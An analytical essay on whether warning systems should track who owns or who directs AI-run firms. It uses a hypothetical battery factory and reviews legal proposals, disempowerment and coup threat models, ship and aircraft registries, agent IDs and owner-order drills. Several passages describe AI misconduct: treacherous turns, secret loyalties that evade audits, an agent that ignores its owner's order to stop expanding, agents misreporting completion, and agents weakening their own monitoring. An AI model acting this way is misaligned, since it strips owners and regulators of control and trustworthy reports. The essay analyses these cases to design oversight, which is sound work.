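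Copying also makes dissolution a weaker threat. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the others file lawsuits, move its assets to sister companies and set up new ones. Human criminals already hide behind networks of shell companies, but they need people to run those companies, and the criminals themselves can go to prison.

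Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require an identifiable person to really control each company and answer for its actions. This is much stricter than Britain's human-director rule, and it is the only one of these proposals that would require human direction instead of recording who owns the firm. Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

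The paid stand-in may be the harder problem. A well-briefed stand-in could answer an investigator's questions about what the firm does, so a better check would be to have the named human order a real change in operations and see whether it happens. This would still show only that a human could direct the firm, and the owner of Harrow Cells might pass after ignoring the company for three years.

California has taken a simpler approach to liability. Since January 2026, people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system have been unable to defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. This prevents an owner from blaming the agent in court, but it leaves open whether the owner was directing the agent.

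### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want to go further than Delaware and make companies the law's main way of dealing with AI agents. They begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that authorised the route.

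The story illustrates two problems of identity. *Thin identity* means linking each action by an AI to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. *Thick identity* means telling the agents apart by sorting them into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs thick identity because owners cannot supervise everything their agents do. To deter an agent directly, the law has to penalize the one that misbehaved.

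Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI agents run. At Harrow Cells it might work as follows:

1. The law requires the company to have an identifiable human owner.
2. The company gets a unique digital certificate, and the owner gives it to an AI manager.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions. One may buy materials for up to $50,000, and another may route trucks but not sell them.
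4. A contract, a loan application or a sale of the company's property has legal effect only if it carries the certificate.

This gives thin identity, because anyone holding a signed contract can trace it to the company and then to its human owner. The owner could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Under Delaware's draft, by contrast, tracing could end at another company rather than a human.

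The certificate helps less when harm doesn't involve a legal transaction, as when a waste tank leaks or a truck hits a pedestrian, because nobody has to present a certificate first. The agents in the story did not sign a contract with the defence contractor either. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. A rule that only A-corps could rent computing power for agents might cover many of these cases, since every agent running on rented computing power would then belong to some company. Agents on private machines or abroad could escape the rule.

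### Why coherent goals might emerge

Thick identity is harder to obtain, because no official can inspect thousands of agents and sort them by their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to do the sorting themselves. An agent needs money, energy and above all computing power to pursue any goal, and in their scheme it would hold these through an A-corp. An AI manager that gave broad powers to an agent with different goals could lose the A-corp's resources, so it would have good reason to choose subordinates carefully, limit their powers and audit them.

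Some managers would get this wrong. Their companies would waste money, lose to competitors and run out of computing power, while better-organised ones survived. Over time, the remaining A-corps would each behave like a single agent with a consistent set of goals. Fines would then deter offences, because the agents able to prevent an offence would have less money for their own plans if the company were fined.

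The agent at Harrow Cells has nothing to lose today, but in an A-corp its own projects would depend on the company's money.

The argument depends on agents looking after resources over long periods, and the agents of 2026 are not very good at this, to judge by Seymour Cash's refunds and the losses in Andon Labs' test. Better models might behave differently. Selection among companies also takes years, while developers replace their models every few months, so a well-run A-corp might have new goals after an update. A human owner might also keep a badly run A-corp in business by adding money.

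The boundaries between companies also may not match the boundaries between agents. If the 40 battery owners who run copies of the same model each set up an A-corp, there would be 40 certificates and 40 apparent agents, even if the copies all behaved alike. Penalizing one would have little effect on a goal that the other 39 shared. Hoel and Aguirre's sister companies raise the same problem on a larger scale.

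### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that all this treats software too much like a person. They reply that incentives require agents to pursue goals and respond to consequences, but not to be conscious. This answers the philosophical objection well, but experiments would need to test whether agents actually respond to fines, and Kolt's doubts about punishing them still apply.

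They also discuss the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. Liability offers limited protection against this, because a fine deters an agent only as long as a court can collect it. An agent that planned to escape the courts would find a company with a bank account, trucks and a factory very useful. But an agent that can achieve much of what it wants lawfully has less reason to take the risk. As Markovic mentions, Salib and Goldstein have argued elsewhere that giving AI systems some rights could make humans safer. That seems more plausible for agents of roughly human ability than for agents that expect to win any confrontation.

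The article's remaining objection concerns AI oligarchy and *gradual disempowerment*, the worry that people could lose influence over the economy without any dramatic takeover. Human ownership of every A-corp is some protection, because people would still have a claim on the profits and could spend them. But the process that is supposed to give A-corps coherent goals would also favour those that kept more of their profits. Suppose two A-corps each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. The first pays its owner 6 percentage points and reinvests 4, while the second pays 1 and reinvests 9. After 20 years, the first is 2.2 times its original size and the second is 5.6 times. Both still have human owners, but the A-corp that pays its owner less controls most of the capital.

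An owner could prevent this by insisting on dividends or taking the certificate back, if the law allowed it. But the owner would have to be paying attention and still be able to make the agent obey. Requiring human ownership ensures neither, so it addresses concerns about who gets the profits better than concerns about who makes the decisions.

### Owners, payers and directors

| Company form or rule | Who owns the firm | Who directs it | Who pays for harm |
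|---|---|---|---|
| Memberless LLC | Nobody | A program, which outsiders might not discover | The company |
| Delaware's AIC | A named member, which may be a company | Publicly, an unnamed AI agent; privately, detailed logs | The company, and sometimes its member |
| A-corp | Identifiable humans | AI agents acting under a certificate that identifies the company | The company, and owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm |
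| Hoel and Aguirre's rule | Whoever owns it now | At least one named human must have real control | The company and the responsible human |

Delaware's draft would show more clearly than any existing ownership register whether AI runs a firm, because each AIC would have to declare it on a public certificate, but it would reveal much less about which AI runs the firm. The A-corp would make it easier to find the human owner and to see which company authorised a contract. But two A-corps with different names might run on the same model, and anyone tracing their decisions to a source would need to know that.

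Neither form was designed to show whether the owner still directs the agent. Delaware's logs could help officials investigate, as could an A-corp's record of permissions, which would show what each agent was able to do. But the public certificate for Harrow Cells would look the same whether its owner had lost control of the firm or checked every large purchase.

The AIC would also be optional. An ordinary LLC already protects the owner of Harrow Cells from most of its debts, and it can use the same agent without putting "AIC" in its name, keeping 7.3 million signed records or asking a committee for permission. The firms that volunteered might be those with the least to hide. If Delaware listed 50 AICs in 2028, observers would know that AI managed at least 50 companies, but they could not conclude that humans directed the state's other two million.

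## Should a warning system track title or direction?

An observer who knew only that an AI agent ran Harrow Cells would not know whether to worry, because most firms run by agents would probably be lawful and useful. A warning about all of them would therefore be worthless. Researchers have described several forms of a narrower danger. In some, the named owners would change, while in others they would stay the same.

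### What the warning is for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone breaking the law or plotting to seize power. It argues that economies serve people largely because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so firms have to attract workers and please customers. If AI did most of the work, firms would need people much less. A firm that kept strict human oversight would lose ground to competitors that let agents decide, so one owner after another would hand over control for sound commercial reasons.

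Many people could keep plenty of money, or even grow richer, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment* and warn that rapid growth could hide it. Share registers might look normal throughout. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, which would be a rule about title, but two of the statistics they propose concern direction: the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.

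Millidge argues that owning capital will not keep people in power during very rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. A duke both owned his estate and decided what to grow on it, so tracking title or direction would not have shown that he was losing influence because other people's assets were growing faster. A warning system would therefore need to track the size of each firm's assets, as well as who owns and directs it.

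The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, contrasts increasing a person's "wealth on paper" with increasing their "effective control over resources". The first is easier to measure, so he expects AI systems to get better at it sooner. In his story, investors "own" (his quotation marks) shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded, though the share register would still correctly list them as owners.

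In Christiano's second, more violent story, some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that is the best way to get it. Later, an automated company may "take the money and run", or military leaders may give an order and find that nothing happens. Records of title might show the theft, but only afterwards. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. It would therefore make sense for a warning system to keep a record of small failures even after somebody has corrected them.

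A few people could also end up with far too much control. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses *secret loyalties*, where an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. The paper is mainly about armies and governments, but it notes that AI systems running a country's industry might be loyal to the industry's owners or, secretly, to the systems' developers. A register would list the owners in both cases.

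Tracking title is more useful in a scenario that they mention but leave out of their main analysis. An AI company that kept growing faster than the rest of the economy could lawfully buy most of a country's resources and effectively become its government. The purchases would leave records, although a chief executive could disguise their scale by buying through subsidiaries and allies' companies. A warning system that only checked whether a human was in charge would miss this, because the company would still have a human chief executive in charge.

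In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask how quickly factories could multiply once robots can build more robots. They expect AI systems to direct human workers first, using sensors and constant advice, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would replace those workers later. If this is right, AI would take over direction while the factories still employed people, and an inspector who looked for factories without workers would notice the change too late.

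Speed is the other difficulty. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with abundant AI labour, the first doublings might take about a year each, though they call their work a rough note. Damon Binder's analysis, discussed in his interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, also gave roughly annual doubling, even with heavy regulation. Someone who reposted the interview commented that Binder had shown such growth was possible but said very little about how likely it is.

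If factory capacity doubled every year, half of it would always be less than a year old. Inspectors who visited each factory on the anniversary of its opening would have seen only the older half. An ownership register would not help them find the rest, because it does not list new factories built by existing companies.

All four accounts are arguments or forecasts, and none documents a factory whose owner has lost control of it. They disagree about what would go wrong, but in most of them the owner keeps title. In the rest, title moves either late or towards a human.

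### The case for title

The best argument for tracking title is that official records of it already exist. Company registers list directors and often owners, land registries list sites, and licensing authorities list trucks. In Britain, anyone can look up the owner of Harrow Cells for free in a few minutes. An engineer and an accountant might need several weeks to work out who directs the firm, and they might still disagree.

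Title also changes through acts that other people can see. To sell the factory, Harrow Cells would need a buyer, a contract, a payment, a new entry in the land registry and probably its bank's consent. Each step leaves a dated record that somebody outside the firm keeps. A fairly simple program could check these records and report whenever one buyer acquired a tenth battery plant.

A warning is also of little use unless somebody can act on it. If the agent at Harrow Cells were buying far more lithium than the factory could use, a court could order the company to stop, freeze its bank account, put a receiver in charge or allow creditors to take the trucks. To do any of this, the court has to know which company owns the factory and who that company's director is.

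Some problems are easiest to find through title alone. For example, matching the company register against death records would reveal a firm whose owner had died, with almost no effort. A similar search would find two companies that own each other. An investigator who started with the agent's logs might read thousands of sensible purchase orders before noticing that the firm no longer had an owner.

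### The case for direction

The agent's choices, not the owner's name, determine whether the grid battery charges tonight or the factory expands next year, and those choices can change within hours. For example, the agent's supplier might install a routine update overnight that makes the agent give more weight to long-term growth. By morning, the agent could have cancelled a planned dividend, doubled the order for cathode powder and asked three builders to quote for a second site. No shares would have been sold, and no public record would have changed.

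If the supplier had 500 customers like Harrow Cells, all 500 firms could change course that night. Anyone who wanted the same influence through ownership would have to buy 500 companies, and people would notice long before the last purchase.

Tracking who directs a firm could also give an earlier warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control may go undetected until people have given up their authority. The paper is about armed forces, but the same could easily happen in a business. Harrow Cells might lose its last experienced plant manager, then its only independent source of reports, and then its ability to run for a week without the agent. Somebody could record each of these changes in direction, even though none involves a transfer of ownership.

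Direction is hard to measure. The agent's share of real authority at Harrow Cells was 95 or 38 per cent, depending on how decisions were weighted. Direction also changes constantly for good reasons, such as an owner switching to a better agent. And people can fake it. If inspectors counted approvals, an owner could approve 500 orders a day without reading any of them.

Another objection is that a central, up-to-date record of who can give orders to every factory and power plant would greatly help anyone who wanted to seize them. The work on coups makes this objection more serious. A government that kept such a record would need to limit what any one official could see, and might do better to leave the details with the firms until it had a reason to ask.

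### Four versions of Harrow Cells

The differences between title and direction are easier to see by comparing four versions of the same firm. All four have the same assets and the same registered owner, who approves the usual 20 decisions a day.

- *Faithful delegation.* The owner set the agent's goals and gets a monthly report from an independent engineer. When the owner asked for a different maintenance schedule last spring, the agent introduced it within two days.
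- *An inattentive owner.* The owner approves the daily 20 on a phone without reading them. The agent would follow a new instruction, but the owner has not given one for three years.
- *An owner unable to overrule the agent.* The owner has told the agent to stop expanding. The agent acknowledged the instruction and is still signing contracts for the second factory.
- *A hidden human.* The previous owner kept the password and writes the agent's instructions. The current owner believes that the agent is simply good at its job.

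| Version | Record of title | Count of who makes decisions | Record of whose instructions take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful delegation | One human owner | The agent makes 9,980 out of 10,000 | The owner's |
| Inattentive owner | One human owner | The agent makes 9,980 out of 10,000 | The owner's, but there are no recent ones |
| Owner unable to overrule | One human owner | The agent makes 9,980 out of 10,000 | Not the owner's |
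| Hidden human | One human owner | The agent makes 9,980 out of 10,000 | The previous owner's |

The record of title is accurate in every version and does not distinguish between them. Neither does a count of who makes the decisions. This limits the usefulness of the statistics that Kulveit and colleagues propose. If the share of major corporate decisions made by AI rose from 5 to 60 per cent in ten years, a government would learn how much it now depended on agents doing as their owners wish, but not which firms had stopped obeying their owners.

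The four differ only in the last column, which is the hardest to fill in. An old log would not show whether the agent would obey an inattentive owner today, so somebody would have to find out whether operations would change if the owner wanted them to.

Faithful delegation should not set off an alarm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a society can depend on AI, or delegate to it for a time, without losing control, as long as people can in practice change the AI's objectives and challenge its decisions. An inattentive owner is a borderline case. A letter from a regulator might be enough to deal with one such owner, but a million of them would leave an economy relying on agents that nobody was checking, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A warning system should therefore count these firms without sounding an alarm for each one.

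The clearest case for an alarm is a factory whose owner cannot overrule the agent that runs it. Humans no longer direct the factory, and it is still growing.

The hidden human is harder to classify. A person does direct the factory, so a system that looked only for the loss of human direction would report nothing. But the registered owner has lost control to someone unknown to creditors and regulators, and if the same person secretly directed 100 firms, the danger would be much like the one Davidson and colleagues describe. To detect this arrangement, an investigator would have to compare the two records and notice that the person giving the orders is not the registered owner.

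Even that comparison might fail if a developer had trained a secret loyalty into the agent, because there would be no suspicious instructions to find. The agent would follow the owner's instructions until one conflicted with the developer's interests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) indicates that auditors who can only test a model from the outside may miss such a loyalty.

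Title becomes useful again once there is something to act on, but how it helps depends on the owner's situation. The inattentive owner can start reading reports, and the owner in the fourth version can change the password. A court would achieve nothing by ordering the third owner to regain control, since that owner is already trying. It would have to go after the company's property instead, for example by freezing the account used to pay the builders.

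### The false-alarm problem

Even a good test of direction would produce mostly false alarms if investigators used it on every firm, because so few firms would have slipped from their owners' control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a million AI-run firms have slipped, and that the test catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would flag 90 firms correctly and about 20,000 wrongly.

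It would correctly flag 90 firms, but it would also flag 2 per cent of the remaining 999,900, or about 20,000 firms with nothing wrong. Only one alarm in 223 would be real. If each alarm took an investigator five days to check, the work would occupy about 450 people for a year. They would find nothing wrong in nearly every case and would probably start to skim, much as Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands after seeing 50 harmless ones.

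Now suppose that investigators test only the 5,000 firms with large physical assets, and that these include 50 of the 100 that have slipped.

| | All AI-run firms | Firms with large physical assets |
|---|---|---|
| Firms tested | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Firms that have slipped | 100 | 50 |
| True alarms | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | About 20,000 | 99 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 0.4% | 31% |
| Slipped firms missed, out of all 100 | 10 | 55 |

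Nearly one alarm in three is now real, and a team of four could check all 144 in a year. But the system misses more than half of the firms that have slipped out of their owners' control. That may be acceptable for firms that can do little damage, such as an automated newsletter, but it is harder to accept for a battery factory that can build another factory.

The improvement in the odds depends entirely on one of the invented numbers. Putting 50 of the 100 slipped firms among the 5,000 large ones assumes that large firms slip 100 times as often as the average firm, and there is no evidence for that. Owners might well watch an expensive factory more closely than a website. If large firms slipped only as often as the average, the 5,000 would contain, on average, half a slipped firm, and an alarm would be no more reliable than before. Restricting the test would still reduce the number of checks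 from about 20,000 to about 100. The stronger reasons to concentrate on large physical assets are therefore that mistakes there are more dangerous and the number of checks is manageable, even if the odds do not improve.

This also settles much of the argument over title and direction, because a warning system can use both, at different stages. Land registries, vehicle licences and grid-connection agreements can identify the 5,000 firms without anyone reading a log. A test of direction can then pick out the firms that need a visit. After that, investigators need the title records again to know whom to call and what a court could freeze. A system based on title alone would never flag the third version of Harrow Cells. If the system tested only direction, that firm would be hard to find among 20,000 others.

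A firm could evade a size threshold by dividing its trucks, factory and battery among three companies, each just below the limit. Investigators would have to add together companies with the same owner, which requires good records of title, and companies that take instructions from the same place, which requires some record of direction. They would also need to include suppliers, because a company that updates the agents at 500 factories might own almost nothing and so fall below the limit.

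Rapid growth would make any fixed threshold obsolete. If the number of firms above it doubled every year, 5,000 would become 160,000 in five years, and the same test would produce about 3,200 false alarms instead of 99.

A second, different test could remove many of these mistakes. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would wrongly flag only about two of the 99 firms. But the errors would often coincide. An owner who failed the first test because he never answers messages would probably fail the second for the same reason.

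### Would owners notice anyway?

A sceptic could reply that people with money at stake already act as a warning system. Owners notice when dividends stop, banks notice missed payments, and unpaid suppliers go to court. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that the human owner of their proposed A-corp will not be inclined to let an AI agent spend the company's assets on private goals that differ from the owner's. Wiblin raised a similar objection when interviewing David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, for the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that if people own all the AI systems, the profits still go to people.

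In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson answers Christiano with the large body of research on people who hire others to act for them. Hanson expects the losses from delegation to grow roughly in line with the benefits, so an owner who delegates twice as much loses twice as much but still comes out ahead. He also points out that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents in their models and still find that employers suffer only modest losses. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune, and argues that it is far from obvious the child would do worse with a cleverer adviser.

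This is a serious argument, because most people hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do. But Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, found that the research seldom covers cases like Hanson's child king, where the employer reasons less well than the agent. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they had found only two papers that did. Most of the models also assume that the employer knows everything the agent could do and that somebody will enforce the contract. A child king with a brilliant adviser has neither that knowledge nor anyone to enforce the contract, unless other adults are watching.

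Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his story required unusually large losses. He said it did not, because AI systems could make the ordinary gains that any agent makes under imperfect supervision and later use them for their own purposes. The economic models measure how much an agent can gain but not what it does with the money afterwards.

Carlier and Davidson side with the sceptics on one point. They accept that people who could not hold AI agents to their contracts would soon realise it and stop using them. This is convincing for an agent that steals or openly disobeys, but much less so for one that makes its owner rich.

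Suppose Harrow Cells would earn $10 million a year under a good human manager. The agent earns $16 million, spends $3 million on equipment the owner would not have chosen, and reports a profit of $13 million. The owner is 30 per cent better off than under the human manager. The bank has a safer loan, the suppliers are paid on time, and no one has any reason to sue. The owner, the bank and the suppliers could all make trouble for the agent, but they would all be worse off if the firm went back to human management. The $3 million would be noticed only if somebody asked what the equipment was for.

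*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms would commonly use AI agents without checking their work. Checking is expensive, and a firm that skips it keeps the gains while other people bear the risk of a disaster. Skipping it can therefore be rational for each firm, even when the agents meet measurable targets in ways that nobody intended. The paper calls the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively while human control disappears. An owner who insisted on checking would also have to compete with owners who did not, which is Duvenaud's answer to the argument that aligned AI would be enough.

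*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a narrower criticism. It accepts that power could become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials, but doubts that the people at the top would also lose control if their AI systems did what they wanted. On this view, the important question is whether agents obey, and the largest firms would be a good place to test that. If the criticism is right, a warning system should find many inattentive owners but almost nobody whose orders are not carried out.

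The sceptics are probably right that a public warning system need not cover firms that lose money. When Bottleneck Labs' agent sent invoices to strangers, the strangers complained and the researchers stopped it. Banks and courts already deal with companies that fail to pay.

But if owners and creditors corrected nine out of ten slipped firms, the rest would be harder to find. Only 10 of the original 100 would be left among the million, and the test would find nine of them, along with the same 20,000 false alarms. Those 10 would also tend to be firms that had given nobody a reason to look, so investigators who searched for missed payments and angry suppliers would not find them. They would have to visit profitable firms with large assets, heavy reinvestment and an owner who had not changed anything for years, and most of those would be well-run businesses with contented owners.

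## How could direction be recorded and checked?

Transport regulators have had to track who runs an aircraft or ship separately from who owns it, because an airliner may belong to a bank that has never employed a pilot, and a tanker may belong to a company with one ship and no staff. Their records suggest what a record of who directs Harrow Cells might look like, and how people would try to get around it.

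### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a scheme that gives separate numbers to a ship, its registered owner and the company that operates it. The latest version (IMO, 2025) requires ship numbers for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, and cargo ships of at least 300. A ship keeps its number for life, even if its flag, name and owner all change.

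Under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, a ship's operator is the "Company", meaning the owner or anyone else, such as a manager, who has taken over responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to carry out the code's duties (definition reproduced by the Australian maritime safety regulator, AMSA 2011). An operator therefore accepts the role in advance, whereas a court has to identify a shadow director afterwards. In the UK, operating a ship without the company's and the owner's identification numbers is a crime, according to the government notice *MGN 660 (M) special measures to enhance maritime safety for merchant ships*.

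Even an honest entry records only part of who directs a ship. The ISM company looks after the crew, maintenance and safety, but a trader who hires the ship for a year usually decides where it sails.

The checks are also fairly light. IMO's *Implementation of resolution A.1215(34)* (2026) explains that a private firm, S&P Global, issues the numbers to companies that apply for them. Applicants must give an address, contact details and "nationality of control", but are not asked to name the people who give the ship its orders. Each year S&P Global sends a list for verification to each flag state, the country where a ship is registered.

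Fleets that evade oil sanctions have exposed the weaknesses of this system. Windward's *Russia Is the Leading Flag for Shadow Fleet Tankers* examines 38 sanctioned tankers flying the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Over three years they had 182 registered owners and 82 ISM managers, or about five owners and two managers per ship. Another 38 tankers, which Cameroon expelled from its register in May 2026, had 94 managers and changed flag 117 times. Windward, which sells ship-tracking data, chose notorious tankers, so these figures do not describe ordinary shipping. Somebody evidently kept the tankers in business through these changes, but an investigator could not identify that person from the numbers alone.

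*Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that many registries do not verify who ultimately owns a ship, and that a ship expelled from one registry can often join another within days. Other operators lie about their ship's flag. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, gives the IMO's latest count as 587 ships, up from 529 in April. The world has more than 100,000 merchant ships, so the records may be sound for most of them and still fail for those whose owners most want to hide.

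The ship's own number has been more reliable because a tanker is hard to disguise, although two of the 38 ships in Windward's first group broadcast a different number. An investigator can also use this permanent number to see that a ship has had five owners in three years, which is a warning. This is a good reason to attach a record of direction to a factory or battery, which stays in place, rather than to an agent, which somebody can copy or replace overnight.

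Enforcement against the ships themselves has also improved the records a little. A warship may board a vessel on the high seas on reasonable suspicion that it has no nationality, without proving who runs it. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* suggests that detentions and the closing of friendly registries pushed many ships onto Russia's own flag. The ships kept carrying oil, but their registration reflected their ties to Russia more accurately.

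### Aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation authorities register each aircraft and separately certify the airline that operates it. American regulations define *operational control* as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". This is close to a definition of direction, and it applies to one flight at a time. A charter airline must list in its manual everyone it has authorised to exercise operational control.

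When an airline leases an aircraft, operational control usually lies with whichever party supplies the crew. The Federal Aviation Administration has warned about sham leases, in which a customer signs a document accepting control of flights that the leasing company actually runs. A signed record of direction would therefore prove little unless someone checked it.

California's driverless-car permits belong to the company responsible for the driving system. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off freeways. The restriction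 also applies to its permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

Waymo said the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions. The company also paused freeway rides in other states. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before returning to California's freeways.

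The DMV responded to behaviour that outsiders could see, and one order to one company changed what the whole fleet did. It did not need to look up who owned each car or decide whether anybody at Waymo was at fault. The order would have worked equally well if a bank had owned the cars. A regulator could similarly stop the agent at Harrow Cells from trading the grid battery until its operator had fixed a fault. But Waymo was easy to find because it had applied for a permit, whereas a factory owner can usually let an AI agent run the factory without asking anyone for permission.

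### What the record could contain

A record for Harrow Cells could fit on one page for each major asset, unlike the millions of signed entries under Delaware's draft. It might look like this:

| Entry | Harrow Cells' answer |
|---|---|
| Agent and model | The agent's name, its developer and the model version |
| Who can change its goals | The owner |
| Who can update it | The supplier, without asking the owner |
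| Who holds its credentials | The owner and the supplier |
| The owner's reserved powers | Replacing the agent, withdrawing money, building or selling a plant |
| Spending that nobody reviews | 40 per cent by value |
| Last test of the owner's orders | Battery and trucks passed; purchasing failed |

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let someone give the agent instructions or use its accounts. The firm should compile the list of who holds them from its computer systems, because an owner working from memory would leave out a previous owner who had kept a password.

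The 40 per cent figure assumes that the owner reviews the 20 largest purchases each day. It leaves out decisions that involve no spending, so the record should also list who may change the battery's settings or the contents of the monthly report.

A supplier can change an agent overnight, so the 28 days that European companies have to report a new beneficial owner would be too long for some entries. The firm could have two days to report a new person with power over the agent. Reporting every software update would send inspectors too many notices, so the firm could keep a dated list of updates for them to read when they visit.

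Several proposals for registering agents include parts of this record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for a tiered register modelled on company law. Each entry would list the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its level of autonomy. Deployers would get legal protections in return for registering. The European Union already requires registration for some high-risk AI systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that this requirement probably leaves out most agents and does not bind a system's behaviour to what its entry describes.

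*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity have a human owner with "genuine accountability", partly to prevent oversight that exists only on paper. At Harrow Cells, that owner would probably be the shareholder again, so the entries on updates and credentials would add more information. *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covered the whole process of delegating authority to an agent, and no federal law on AI identity in the United States.

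### Identifying the agent

A model's name is too vague for the first entry, because thousands of firms may use the same model. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance*, which is roughly one running copy with its own user and history. The ID has a unique identifier and attributes such as safety documents, past incidents and links to any other agents that the instance created or that created it.

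The simplest identifier has two parts. The first is shared by every instance of a system, and the second is unique to each instance. For the 40 battery owners who each run a copy of the same model, a regulator could use the first part to add up the megawatts that one system controls and the second to count the copies. The first part would also change whenever the model did, so an inspector would know that Harrow Cells had a different agent even if the agent's name stayed the same.

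The links between agents would help if the main agent at Harrow Cells created one agent to buy cathode powder and another to book trucks. If the buying agent cheated a supplier, an investigator could trace it to the main agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues use a similar example about scam phone calls, but admit that the scammers could run their own agents without IDs. An ID can also be stolen or lent. A factory that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would have no outside deployer to issue an ID, and would need another simple way to get one.

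*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to link an agent to a legal person, as a licence plate links a car to its keeper. A trusted intermediary could hold the legal person's name and reveal it only to someone with a good reason to ask. In the paper's example of a company run by agents, at least one human is accountable for each agent. The paper also suggests certificates stating how much autonomy an agent is allowed.

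Certificates can mislead, though. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than the others, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a certificate. A voluntary certificate of human direction could likewise attract firms that lack such direction.

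Arbel and colleagues would make IDs harder to avoid by requiring businesses to check the credentials of any agent they deal with, and perhaps making them share liability if they don't. This could work well for Harrow Cells because it has to buy materials and sell batteries. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether agent IDs would be effective or practical at scale. Even a perfect ID would be the same in all four versions of Harrow Cells, because it identifies the agent, not the person whose wishes the agent carries out.

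### Timing an order

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, so a check on direction should not rely on the agent's own account. The most direct check is a drill in which the owner orders a change and someone times how long the firm takes to carry it out.

At Harrow Cells it could work as follows:

1. An inspector visits the owner in person, because the agent may read the owner's email.
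2. They choose three safe, reversible orders that the owner has not given before, and agree how long a competent human manager would need for each.
3. The owner gives the orders in the usual way.
4. The inspector watches for the change in records that the agent does not keep.
5. The inspector looks again some weeks later to see whether any lasting order is still in force.

Suppose the drill has these results:

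| Order | Time allowed | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold half the battery's charge in reserve for two evenings | 1 hour | Grid operator's meter | Done in 20 minutes |
| Keep all trucks off one toll road for a week | Until the next morning | Toll records | Done by the next morning |
| Buy a tenth of the cathode powder from a second supplier | 10 days | Invoices and bank payments | Not done after 20 days |

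The owner directs the battery and the trucks but may not direct purchasing. The third result could have an innocent explanation, such as a second supplier whose powder failed a quality test. The inspector might count the result as a pass if the agent told the owner about this immediately, but would have found a serious problem if the agent reported the order as complete.

The drill is fairly cheap. At the earlier prices, a full night's trading with the battery makes $5,500 profit after wear, so keeping half the charge in reserve costs about $2,750 an evening. Two evenings cost $5,500, plus a little extra for truck routes and powder.

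The inspector should also time how long the owner takes to give the orders, because an inattentive owner might need two days to find the password even if the agent then obeys within minutes. The third version of Harrow Cells, where the owner cannot overrule the agent, should fail. The fourth might pass, because the previous owner could let harmless orders go through to avoid suspicion. To find a hidden human, the inspector could cancel every password, issue new ones to the registered owner, and see who complains or whether the firm starts to behave differently.

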